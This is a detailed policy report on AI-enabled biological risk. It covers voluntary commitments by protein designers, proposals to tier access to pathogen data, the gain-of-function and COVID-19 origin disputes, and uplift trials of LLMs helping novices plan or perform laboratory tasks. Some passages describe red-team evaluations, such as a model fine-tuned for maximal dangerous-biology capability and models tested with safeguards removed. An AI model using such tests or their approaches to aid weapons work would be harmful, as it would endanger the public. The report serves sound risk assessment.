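Some groups are trying to build safeguards that don't reduce what a model knows. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a filter for a protein-design tool that checks the structure and function of the protein a user wants to target, as well as its sequence. NTI says the filter works in one specific setting and calls it a first step. The filter would probably be most useful on a website, since people who run an open model on their own computers decide which filters to keep.

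### What protein designers promised

In March 2024, two months before the AlphaFold 3 dispute, a group of scientists published voluntary commitments on using AI to design proteins. The Decoder counted 131 signatories, including Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known advocates of open AI models. The signatories promised to do research only for the benefit of society, to avoid dangerous work, to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, and to help improve that screening.

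The promise about DNA was the most concrete and the easiest for defenders of openness to accept. It put the check at the point where somebody turns a digital design into a physical molecule, so developers could keep releasing their models. But it bound only the people who signed, and a person planning an attack would not sign. The other commitments were voluntary too. Signatories judged for themselves whether their work was dangerous, and nobody was assigned to check. The commitments also set no threshold at which a developer should withhold a model.

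### The 2026 debate over data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed firmer rules, under which governments and funders would restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. Its 12 authors, from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere, included Michael Imperiale, who had sided with scientists in many earlier disputes, and Robert Pollack, who had warned Paul Berg about the planned tumor virus experiment before Asilomar.

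More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal, made after a conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, to prevent people from using AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". The appeal also called for controls on access to data, and four of the framework's 12 authors had joined it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, which came later. Their endorsement shows support for the general idea, but not for the specific rules in *Science*.

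In the companion paper, which has many of the same authors, Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels. Level 0, which holds the vast majority of the data, has no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic data on the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Higher levels cover data that connect a virus's genes to its behavior, such as how easily it spreads, and level 4 is for data on variants more dangerous than those in nature. At the strictest levels, approved researchers would run their code on a secure server and take away only checked results. The rules would apply to new data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

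The paper presents this as good for open models, because developers have less reason to worry about what someone might do with a model after release if the riskiest data are hard to get. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, told Axios that companies now have to guess which data to leave out because they have no expert guidance. She wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data, but said "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

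Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model needs data about what viruses do before it can predict what they do. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the framework if that approach works well enough in general. Gitter has also pointed out that some older non-AI methods do about as well as AI models on certain predictions about viruses. Limits on new data would do less to prevent misuse if people can get similar results from what is already public.

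Critics also worry about who would lose access. Ewan Callaway's feature in *Nature* in May 2026 covered both advocates of strict gatekeeping and people who fear its effects. According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary by protein designers, some experts warned that badly designed safeguards could slow science, especially for researchers with few resources who rely on open software to study and fight disease. The exception for outbreaks might not help a laboratory in a poor country that studies an endemic disease. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes important for monitoring such diseases as well as for stopping epidemics.

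Many scientists also think the tools help defenders more than attackers, because the same software can design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. They add that making and testing a pathogen in a laboratory remains difficult whatever a computer predicts. The Rosetta Commons summary also mentions a shortage of good data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Skeptics can take this shortage as a sign that the danger is still distant, but Bloomfield and colleagues see it as a reason to act now, because governments can still control data that nobody has produced yet.

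Even researchers who accept the argument for limiting access to models may have little reason to do so. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says these committees reward open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to count software at all, and most still wouldn't count a model that only vetted users can access. A laboratory that restricted its model would also have to pay to run it for other people. The author supports the proposals for tiered access but worries that they will be hard to carry out in the academic labs that develop many of the newest models.

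### Open-weight language models

Restrictions on open weights would affect far more people if they covered LLMs. In July 2024, after studying open-weight models, an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor them, because it saw too little evidence to justify restrictions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), written by researchers at Princeton, at Cohere and Mistral, two AI companies that release weights, and elsewhere, reached a similar view that December. It found that research on AI's biological risks was immature and often speculative, and that the models of the time posed no immediate danger.

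Defenders of open models usually ask how much a model adds to what people can already get, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. This makes sense for a single release but can mislead over a series, because if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release adds much risk, but ten together might.

OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to see what a determined attacker might achieve, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

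A future open model might fail such a test. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Open-weight models have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within about a year. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who also co-wrote the *Science* proposal, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful American models for national security risks. But the US government's voluntary review framework reportedly leaves out open models, so the decision to release one would probably rest with its developer.

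## Distrust between virologists and gain-of-function critics after COVID-19

Virologists had spent years answering warnings that their experiments might start a pandemic before AI companies began asking biologists about pandemic risk. At first, virologists and their critics argued mostly about probabilities and benefits. After COVID-19, they also accused each other of dishonesty. Some of the people involved in the dispute now work on AI.

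### The argument before 2020

After the H5N1 papers were published, critics asked whether anyone should do such experiments at all. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted their benefits as well as their safety. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes one of his reasons. A drug-resistant flu that had recently spread worldwide carried a mutation that virologists had already tested. In the laboratory, the mutation had severely weakened a common flu strain, but it became an advantage as that strain evolved in nature. Lipsitch concluded that a result about one strain could mislead people watching for the next. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, replied that the work had already shown countries the need to stockpile bird flu vaccines.

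In 2014 Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who now directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory working for a year with a new, transmissible flu had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. The virologist Michael Imperiale thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, which would mean one pandemic every 80 to 800 years. Ron Fouchier, who led the other H5N1 study, objected that the records didn't reflect his laboratory's extra precautions. By his own figures, an infection would spread from the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a million, so readers mostly had to decide whose assumptions to trust.

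That summer, dozens of employees at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storage room, and the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. In July, about 20 people, including Lipsitch, Inglesby and Imperiale, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, but the statement they agreed on emphasized assessing risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds signed a rival statement, Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards. Its organizer, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University, argued that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. A colleague wondered on Racaniello's podcast whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like".

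In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of flu and certain coronaviruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a committee in the health department began reviewing proposals one by one. The committee's members were anonymous, which neither side liked. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the Washington Post in 2019 that the government was approving dangerous experiments in secret. Scientists under review found the process slow and hard to understand. One scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 to study mutations that had already appeared naturally in the COVID-19 virus. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed.

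### "Proximal Origin" and the private messages

At the end of January 2020 Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told Anthony Fauci that some features of the new coronavirus might look engineered. Fauci ran the NIH institute that funds most American research on infectious disease. The next day Andersen and other virologists discussed the question on a private call with Fauci, the NIH director Francis Collins and the head of the Wellcome Trust. In March, Andersen and four co-authors published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that nobody had deliberately engineered the virus, and added that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

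The authors' private messages became public in 2023 during a US House subcommittee investigation. In early February 2020, Andersen had written that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because scientists in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. Andrew Rambaut, another author, worried about the uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accident. He suggested that since they couldn't tell natural evolution from an escape, they should be content to attribute the virus to natural processes. In April, a month after the paper appeared, Andersen still had not fully ruled out the involvement of laboratory culture.

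Andersen and a co-author, Robert Garry, told the subcommittee in July 2023 that they had changed their minds because of new evidence. For example, a feature that had looked suspicious turned up in coronaviruses from pangolins. Republicans on the subcommittee accused them of helping Fauci and Collins cover up a possible leak, while Democrats said the documents didn't show that Fauci had directed the paper.

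The lead author was less confident in private than the published sentence suggested, and readers had no way of knowing that the authors had discussed the politics of their conclusion. Critics have good reason to object to that, whatever caused the pandemic. However, scientists often change their minds within weeks, and the messages don't show where the virus came from.

Other disclosures deepened the distrust. In February 2020, a letter in *The Lancet* condemned "conspiracy theories" about the virus's origin. Its organizer, Peter Daszak, led EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Congressional investigators later found that a top aide to Fauci had used a private email account to write to Daszak and others in an attempt to avoid public-records requests. At a hearing in May 2024, Democrats stressed that the investigation had found no evidence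 that EcoHealth's research caused the pandemic, but they joined Republicans in criticizing the group for failing to meet reporting requirements. The Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's grants that month and barred it from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

### What official assessments say

Investigators have not found an infected animal or a laboratory record that would settle how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Official bodies have reached different conclusions, usually with little confidence.

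| Body | Made public | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council | June 2023 | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low |
| US Department of Energy | June 2023 | Laboratory accident | Low |
| FBI | June 2023 | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| CIA, previously undecided | January 2025 | Research-related | Low |
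| World Health Organization's scientific advisory group | June 2025 | Spread from animals, with a laboratory accident not ruled out | Not graded |

The Trump administration endorses the lab-leak theory without hedging. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19" and begins with the "Proximal Origin" paper. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Fauci of steering intelligence agencies away from investigating US-funded coronavirus research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. Gabbard is a political appointee, and Fauci has long denied suppressing the idea of a lab leak.

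### The virologists' case

In January 2023, 156 virologists published a joint defense of their field in three American Society for Microbiology journals. In *Virology under the Microscope*, Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) complained that a "small but vocal group" had mixed legitimate questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty over where COVID-19 came from. They considered both a laboratory origin and an animal origin plausible but thought the evidence favored animals. Members of the Australasian Virology Society later published a statement supporting the article.

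Goodrum and colleagues argued that "gain of function" describes a technique rather than a danger. Biologists use it to make viruses that attack tumors, bacteria that produce insulin and crops that survive drought. They also used it to make one COVID-19 vaccine, a harmless virus altered to carry a coronavirus protein. Goodrum and colleagues said that the vast majority of virology experiments couldn't make a pandemic more likely, and that universities, funders and journals already reviewed the few that could. They accepted that some experiments are too risky to do, but wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to decide which ones, with Congress providing oversight instead of passing detailed laws.

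Virologists also saw a risk to public health. They thought that unfounded accusations against Chinese laboratories would damage the partnerships the US relies on to detect new flu strains early, and that tighter rules might slow work on vaccines and drugs for the next outbreak.

Officials appear to have mislabeled routine work. Undark reports that Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his lab's seasonal flu research after the 2014 pause, although he wasn't proposing to create a new virus. In 2017, University of Pittsburgh biosafety officers who thought Seema Lakdawala's weakened bird flu viruses fell under special federal controls brought police to her lab to confiscate them. The FBI called, and Lakdawala hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, but the university says it followed its protocols. Lakdawala, who co-wrote the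 2023 article, says virologists now avoid experiments that might matter for public health.

### The critics' case

Three months later, ASM printed a reply, Bahry's *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023), in one of the same journals. Bahry accepted that the virus might have come from a market, but thought nobody had shown that it did. One influential study had found that early cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan. Bahry noted that officials had searched for cases at the market and in nearby hospitals, which could have produced such a cluster wherever the outbreak began. The study had tested for this by removing the cases nearest the market, and the pattern remained. Bahry compared this to surveying only New Yorkers, discarding those nearest Central Park, and concluding from the rest that most of humanity lives around the park. Supporters of the market theory point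 out in response that doctors identified some of the first patients before anyone suspected the market.

The disputed benefits of gain-of-function research are easier to check. Bahry reviewed the experiments that Goodrum and colleagues had listed as useful and found that none of those that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by US regulators. Bahry called the vaccine example a "red herring" because nobody had worried that it would start a pandemic. Bahry thought that the riskiest work could still produce basic knowledge with unpredictable uses, and that virologists should defend it openly on that ground.

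Bahry was angriest about a sentence in the virologists' article that said most of them had been "open-minded" about the virus's origin. Many people remembered prominent scientists calling the laboratory theory a conspiracy, and Facebook removing posts that said the virus was man-made. Bahry thought virologists would lose more trust by denying this than by admitting it.

Other critics object to how the field is governed. For years NIH funded the research, helped decide which projects needed extra review, and was led by people who had publicly defended it. Laura Kahn, a physician who worked on biosecurity at Princeton, told Undark that virologists should have asked whether they could have been responsible for the pandemic, but that prominent ones made the question taboo. Kahn advises Biosafety Now, a group founded in 2023 to campaign for strict, independent regulation. Its co-founder Bryce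 Nickels, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, said critics are "yelling" because many of them think research killed millions of people and nothing changed.

The charge that virologists united against criticism fits the letters of 2020 much better than the field as a whole. Several virologists signed a letter in *Science* in May 2021 calling for a proper investigation of both the natural-origin and lab-leak theories, and ASM published Bahry's paper. The charge that the field judged the risks of its own research is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how the pandemic began.

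### Harassment and public trust

Felicia Goodrum, the lead author of the virologists' article, told Undark that many colleagues won't discuss these issues in public because they fear retaliation. People had written online that virologists "should be dead".

Two surveys suggest that such abuse was common during the pandemic. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 and found that 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats. For a 2022 survey, *Science* emailed 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19. Of the 510 who replied, 38% reported at least one type of attack, from insults to death threats. Scientists who had been attacked were probably more likely to reply, and if nobody who didn't reply had been attacked, the share would be about 2%. Both surveys also covered vaccines, masks and treatments,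 so they can't show how much of the abuse came from the dispute over the virus's origin.

Virologists also complain about how some of the critics behave. In March 2024 Rutgers received a conduct complaint about social media posts by Nickels and Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who advises Biosafety Now. Nickels disputed the allegations and said scientists on the other side had been abrasive too.

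Public trust in scientists fell over the same period. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, then rose to 76% in an October 2024 survey of 9,593 people. Over the whole period, it fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. This partisan gap is consistent with Bahry's warning about trust, but arguments over school closures, masks and vaccine mandates could have caused it on their own.

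### New rules since 2024

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a new policy on dual-use research and on pathogens altered to have more pandemic potential. The policy grew out of work that the government's biosecurity board began in January 2020 and put on hold when the pandemic arrived. It covered more kinds of experiment and required more reporting of safety problems. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects.

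Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Lipsitch supported it cautiously, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That summer NIH suspended dozens of projects. The White House then missed the 120-day deadline, which frustrated critics who spoke to Reason (2025).

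The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the consequences could be severe. Research that "could potentially" have such a result may go ahead if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet the stricter definition. Scientists must state in writing whether their projects qualify, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

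The new policy gives critics much of what they asked for. Its review board has to name its members and publish annual reports, unlike the anonymous committee it replaces. Jay Bhattacharya became NIH director in 2025 after years of criticizing the agency's former leaders over the pandemic. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presented the policy as fulfilling a promise of transparent oversight.

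ASM (2026) objected the next day that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between banned and reviewable research is ambiguous. The text supports this complaint, since a scientist who fails to recognize that an experiment has unexpectedly crossed the line can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if the mistake was honest. ASM's Allen Segal said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

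The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review board and 17 November for agencies' guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements. NIH has separately proposed a biosafety policy covering all biohazards, which would replace the guidelines it wrote after Asilomar. The comment period on the draft closed on 19 October.

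The new policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and according to a footnote, such a ban would require legislation. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would put funding decisions under a board appointed by the president. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024 with bipartisan support. Nickels regarded the bill as a de facto ban and welcomed it, while ASM opposed it. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who wrote the first draft of the Cambridge group's statement, also thought the bill would expose science to political interference, and suggested that the two sides of the 2014 debate unite against it.

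### From viruses to AI

Several people are involved in both disputes. Inglesby, who calculated the risk of flu research in 2014, co-wrote the 2026 proposal in *Science* to restrict some pathogen data used to train AI models. In September 2026, after Anthropic reported blocking users who wanted help with gain-of-function work, Inglesby pointed out that no US policy requires biological risk assessments of AI models (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). His center has received large grants from the EA funder Coefficient Giving, but its staff don't all agree about virology. His colleague Gigi Gronvall told Undark that policymakers were worrying about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab".

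Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, made nearly the same argument about virus discovery and about AI. In 2021 he began campaigning against a US program to discover new animal viruses, arguing that a public list of those most likely to cause a pandemic would show attackers which ones to make. In 2023 his group was among the first to warn that LLMs might help people obtain such viruses. Many virologists believe that discovering viruses is how the world prepares for the next outbreak, so they had reason to see his campaign against the program as a threat to their work.

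The rules on risky biology and AI also overlap. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity board was already considering software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2025 order on gain-of-function research also reopened the federal rules on DNA synthesis screening, which the Biden administration had written in response to an order on AI. The 2026 policy allows purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on a US list of concern. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The policy also lists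 an "information hazard", Bostrom's term, among the severe consequences that can make research too dangerous to fund.

There is little direct evidence that virologists who feel falsely accused of causing one pandemic are skeptical when AI researchers warn of another, though they might well be. Goodrum and colleagues don't mention AI, and the virologists who described their grievances to Undark talked about funders, biosafety officers and Congress. Imperiale's record suggests that the quarrel needn't determine anyone's view of AI. He joined the Cambridge group in 2014, signed the virologists' defense in 2023, and co-wrote the proposal to restrict pathogen data in 2026.

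## Are warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons alarmist?

Many people who study biological weapons accept that AI models can supply a lot of biological knowledge but doubt that this would help an attacker much. They think AI companies and safety groups confuse answering hard questions with doing hard laboratory work. Those who issue the warnings reply that critics judge the danger by old models and unskilled attackers. Researchers have run several relevant trials, and both sides cite the largest one.

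### The critics' case

The critics' oldest argument is about laboratory skill. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that analysts pay too much attention to published information and too little to the people who have to use it. Vogel examined the 2002 poliovirus experiment and found that one step depended on know-how that even experienced laboratory workers struggled to master.

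Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University reached a similar conclusion about whole weapons programs in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet and Iraqi programs had money, staff and documents, but their scientists also needed to work together for years, and secrecy slowed them down by keeping them from sharing what they had learned. If this is right, a chatbot mostly supplies information, which was already the easiest part to get.

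Critics also point out that few people have attempted biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, experimented with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and is not known to have hurt anyone with either. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Anthropic agrees that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused limited casualties.

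Biology may also limit what an attacker can make. *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina reposted by Portside, explains that viruses are typically very deadly or very contagious, but not both. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles is extremely contagious but kills a much smaller share. Jetelina thinks this trade-off is very hard, though not impossible, to get around.

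Finally, critics question the motives of the people giving warnings. Jetelina asks whether talk of AI threatening humanity is partly hype before a stock-market listing, or a distraction from less popular subjects such as the industry's use of natural resources, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers it is powerful. Researchers and nonprofits can win grants and attention by studying a frightening threat.

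### The reply

People who take the threat seriously reply that a lack of tacit knowledge mainly holds back beginners. A state laboratory already has skilled staff, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on an experienced scientist. AI could save such people time or fill in for a missing specialist. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that AI developers relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier when they judged their models safe, since determined people have sometimes taught themselves difficult technical work from written instructions.

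The trade-off between deadliness and contagion has exceptions. Smallpox spread well and killed about 30% of the people it infected. A virus can also cause a catastrophe without being extreme in either respect. The 1918 flu killed only a small share of those it infected, but by one estimate that Anthropic cites, it killed 2% of the world's population.

Biological attacks may have been rare because few people want to use biological weapons, or because those who want to can't. If the second explanation is right, the past is a poor guide to a world in which AI makes such attacks easier. Some people may already be trying. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

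Incentives can favor understating the risk as well as exaggerating it, since a company that wants to release a model without costly safeguards has a reason to find it harmless.

Like the effective altruists, many people who warn about AI-enabled bioweapons would act on even a small chance of catastrophe. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defenses in place before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Waiting for the clearest proof of the danger would mean waiting for a successful attack. Critics can answer that this reasoning would justify precautions against almost any imaginable catastrophe. Applying it sensibly requires some idea of how much AI changes the odds, which researchers try to estimate with uplift trials.

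### Tests of the 2023 models

In January 2024, RAND published the results of one of the first exercises to test whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three people to play terrorists planning a large attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM from 2023. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI, and none of the plans was good enough to work.

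This was reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 didn't greatly improve an attacker's chances. But with only four teams working without AI, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. The other teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results don't show what a model could do without its safeguards.

The same month, OpenAI published a test of GPT-4 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Half of the participants used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The biologists gained more than the students, an early hint that skilled people may get more out of a model.

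### The decisions of 2025

The National Academies' March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, was mostly about biological design tools. It found that existing tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that nobody had the data to train a tool that could. It also found that AI does not remove the physical barriers, because somebody still has to make and test whatever the software designs.

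The first finding soon became outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. The result also supports the finding about physical barriers, because skilled people had to do the testing and bacteriophages are much simpler than most viruses that infect people.

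Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. It based this decision partly on a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those using versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 without safeguards scored 42% and 63%.

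Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70%. Opus 4 fell short of it by less than the trial's 13-point margin of error. Every participant also made critical mistakes.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It added the safeguards meant for models with "high" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

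Both companies had said only that they could no longer rule out their models giving serious help to beginners. People who heard that a model had "reached the bioweapons threshold" may have thought the company had watched a beginner succeed. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was still unsure because it didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge mattered, and it could test models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

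Anthropic also said it generally saved expensive uplift trials for its weaker models, because any model at least as capable as Opus 4 would get the stricter safeguards anyway. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it leaves the public with less evidence about how much the strongest models help beginners.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, up to eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, which together resembled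 the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to a group that also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that block dangerous biology. All participants got four hours of training in using LLMs, but no protocol or teacher. The staff who graded the work didn't know which group had produced it.

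The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The other results were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

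Participants got less from the models than benchmark scores would suggest. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both called YouTube their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, those with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

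The trial partly supported the tacit-knowledge argument. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder for novices than experts had expected. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet learned to do it, so some tacit knowledge may be available from a good video.

### Why both sides cite it

Critics usually quote the main result, in which AI made no significant difference, while people who give warnings quote the secondary results. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, acknowledges the gap between what models know and what novices can do. But it also takes the progress on individual steps as a sign that AI could provide some uplift.

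Both readings are possible because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it leaves open whether the models gave a modest benefit or none.

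People who accepted the estimate of 1.4 could still disagree about how much it matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people and that AI makes it 1.4 times as likely. If the chance of an attack without AI was 1 in 1,000 a year, AI adds 400 expected deaths a year. If it was 1 in a million, AI adds 0.4. No uplift trial measures the chance of an attack without AI, and people who succeed at a laboratory task might still fail to carry out an attack.

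The work was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and worked on tasks the researchers had separated and sometimes simplified. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say the results should not be used to estimate the worst case with frontier AI models.

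The trial is also some evidence against the charge that money drives the findings. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the board that authorized publication, but the main result did little to support the warnings.

### Trials since then

Researchers have found much larger effects when people work only on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes an experiment in which novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people who have studied some biology at university may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

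Anthropic tested more experienced people in April 2026 by asking biologists to write virology protocols with help from Claude Mythos Preview. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, their protocols contained far fewer critical failures than those of people who had only the internet, but still averaged more than four each.

Automation may eventually make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench*, AI agents beat the median human expert at all three tasks, one of which was writing code for laboratory robots. In three experiments, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote code that a robot used to assemble DNA correctly. This weakens the argument that an AI model always needs a person with manual skill, although somebody still had to own the robot, load it and choose a task it could do.

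In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes one of the newest trials. It tested whether Reflection's Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, does. The company said it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. That seems too strong for a test with few participants and one extreme result. It would be safer to say that the test didn't detect any material help.

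| Trial | Models | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two LLMs from 2023 | 36 people planning an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists and 50 students answering questions | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | People planning how to acquire a weapon | 63% with AI, 25% without |
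| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the central tasks |
| Computer tasks in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026 | Several LLMs | Novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, 2026, in jc-aiwiki | Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists writing protocols | 4.3 critical failures with AI, 11.6 without |
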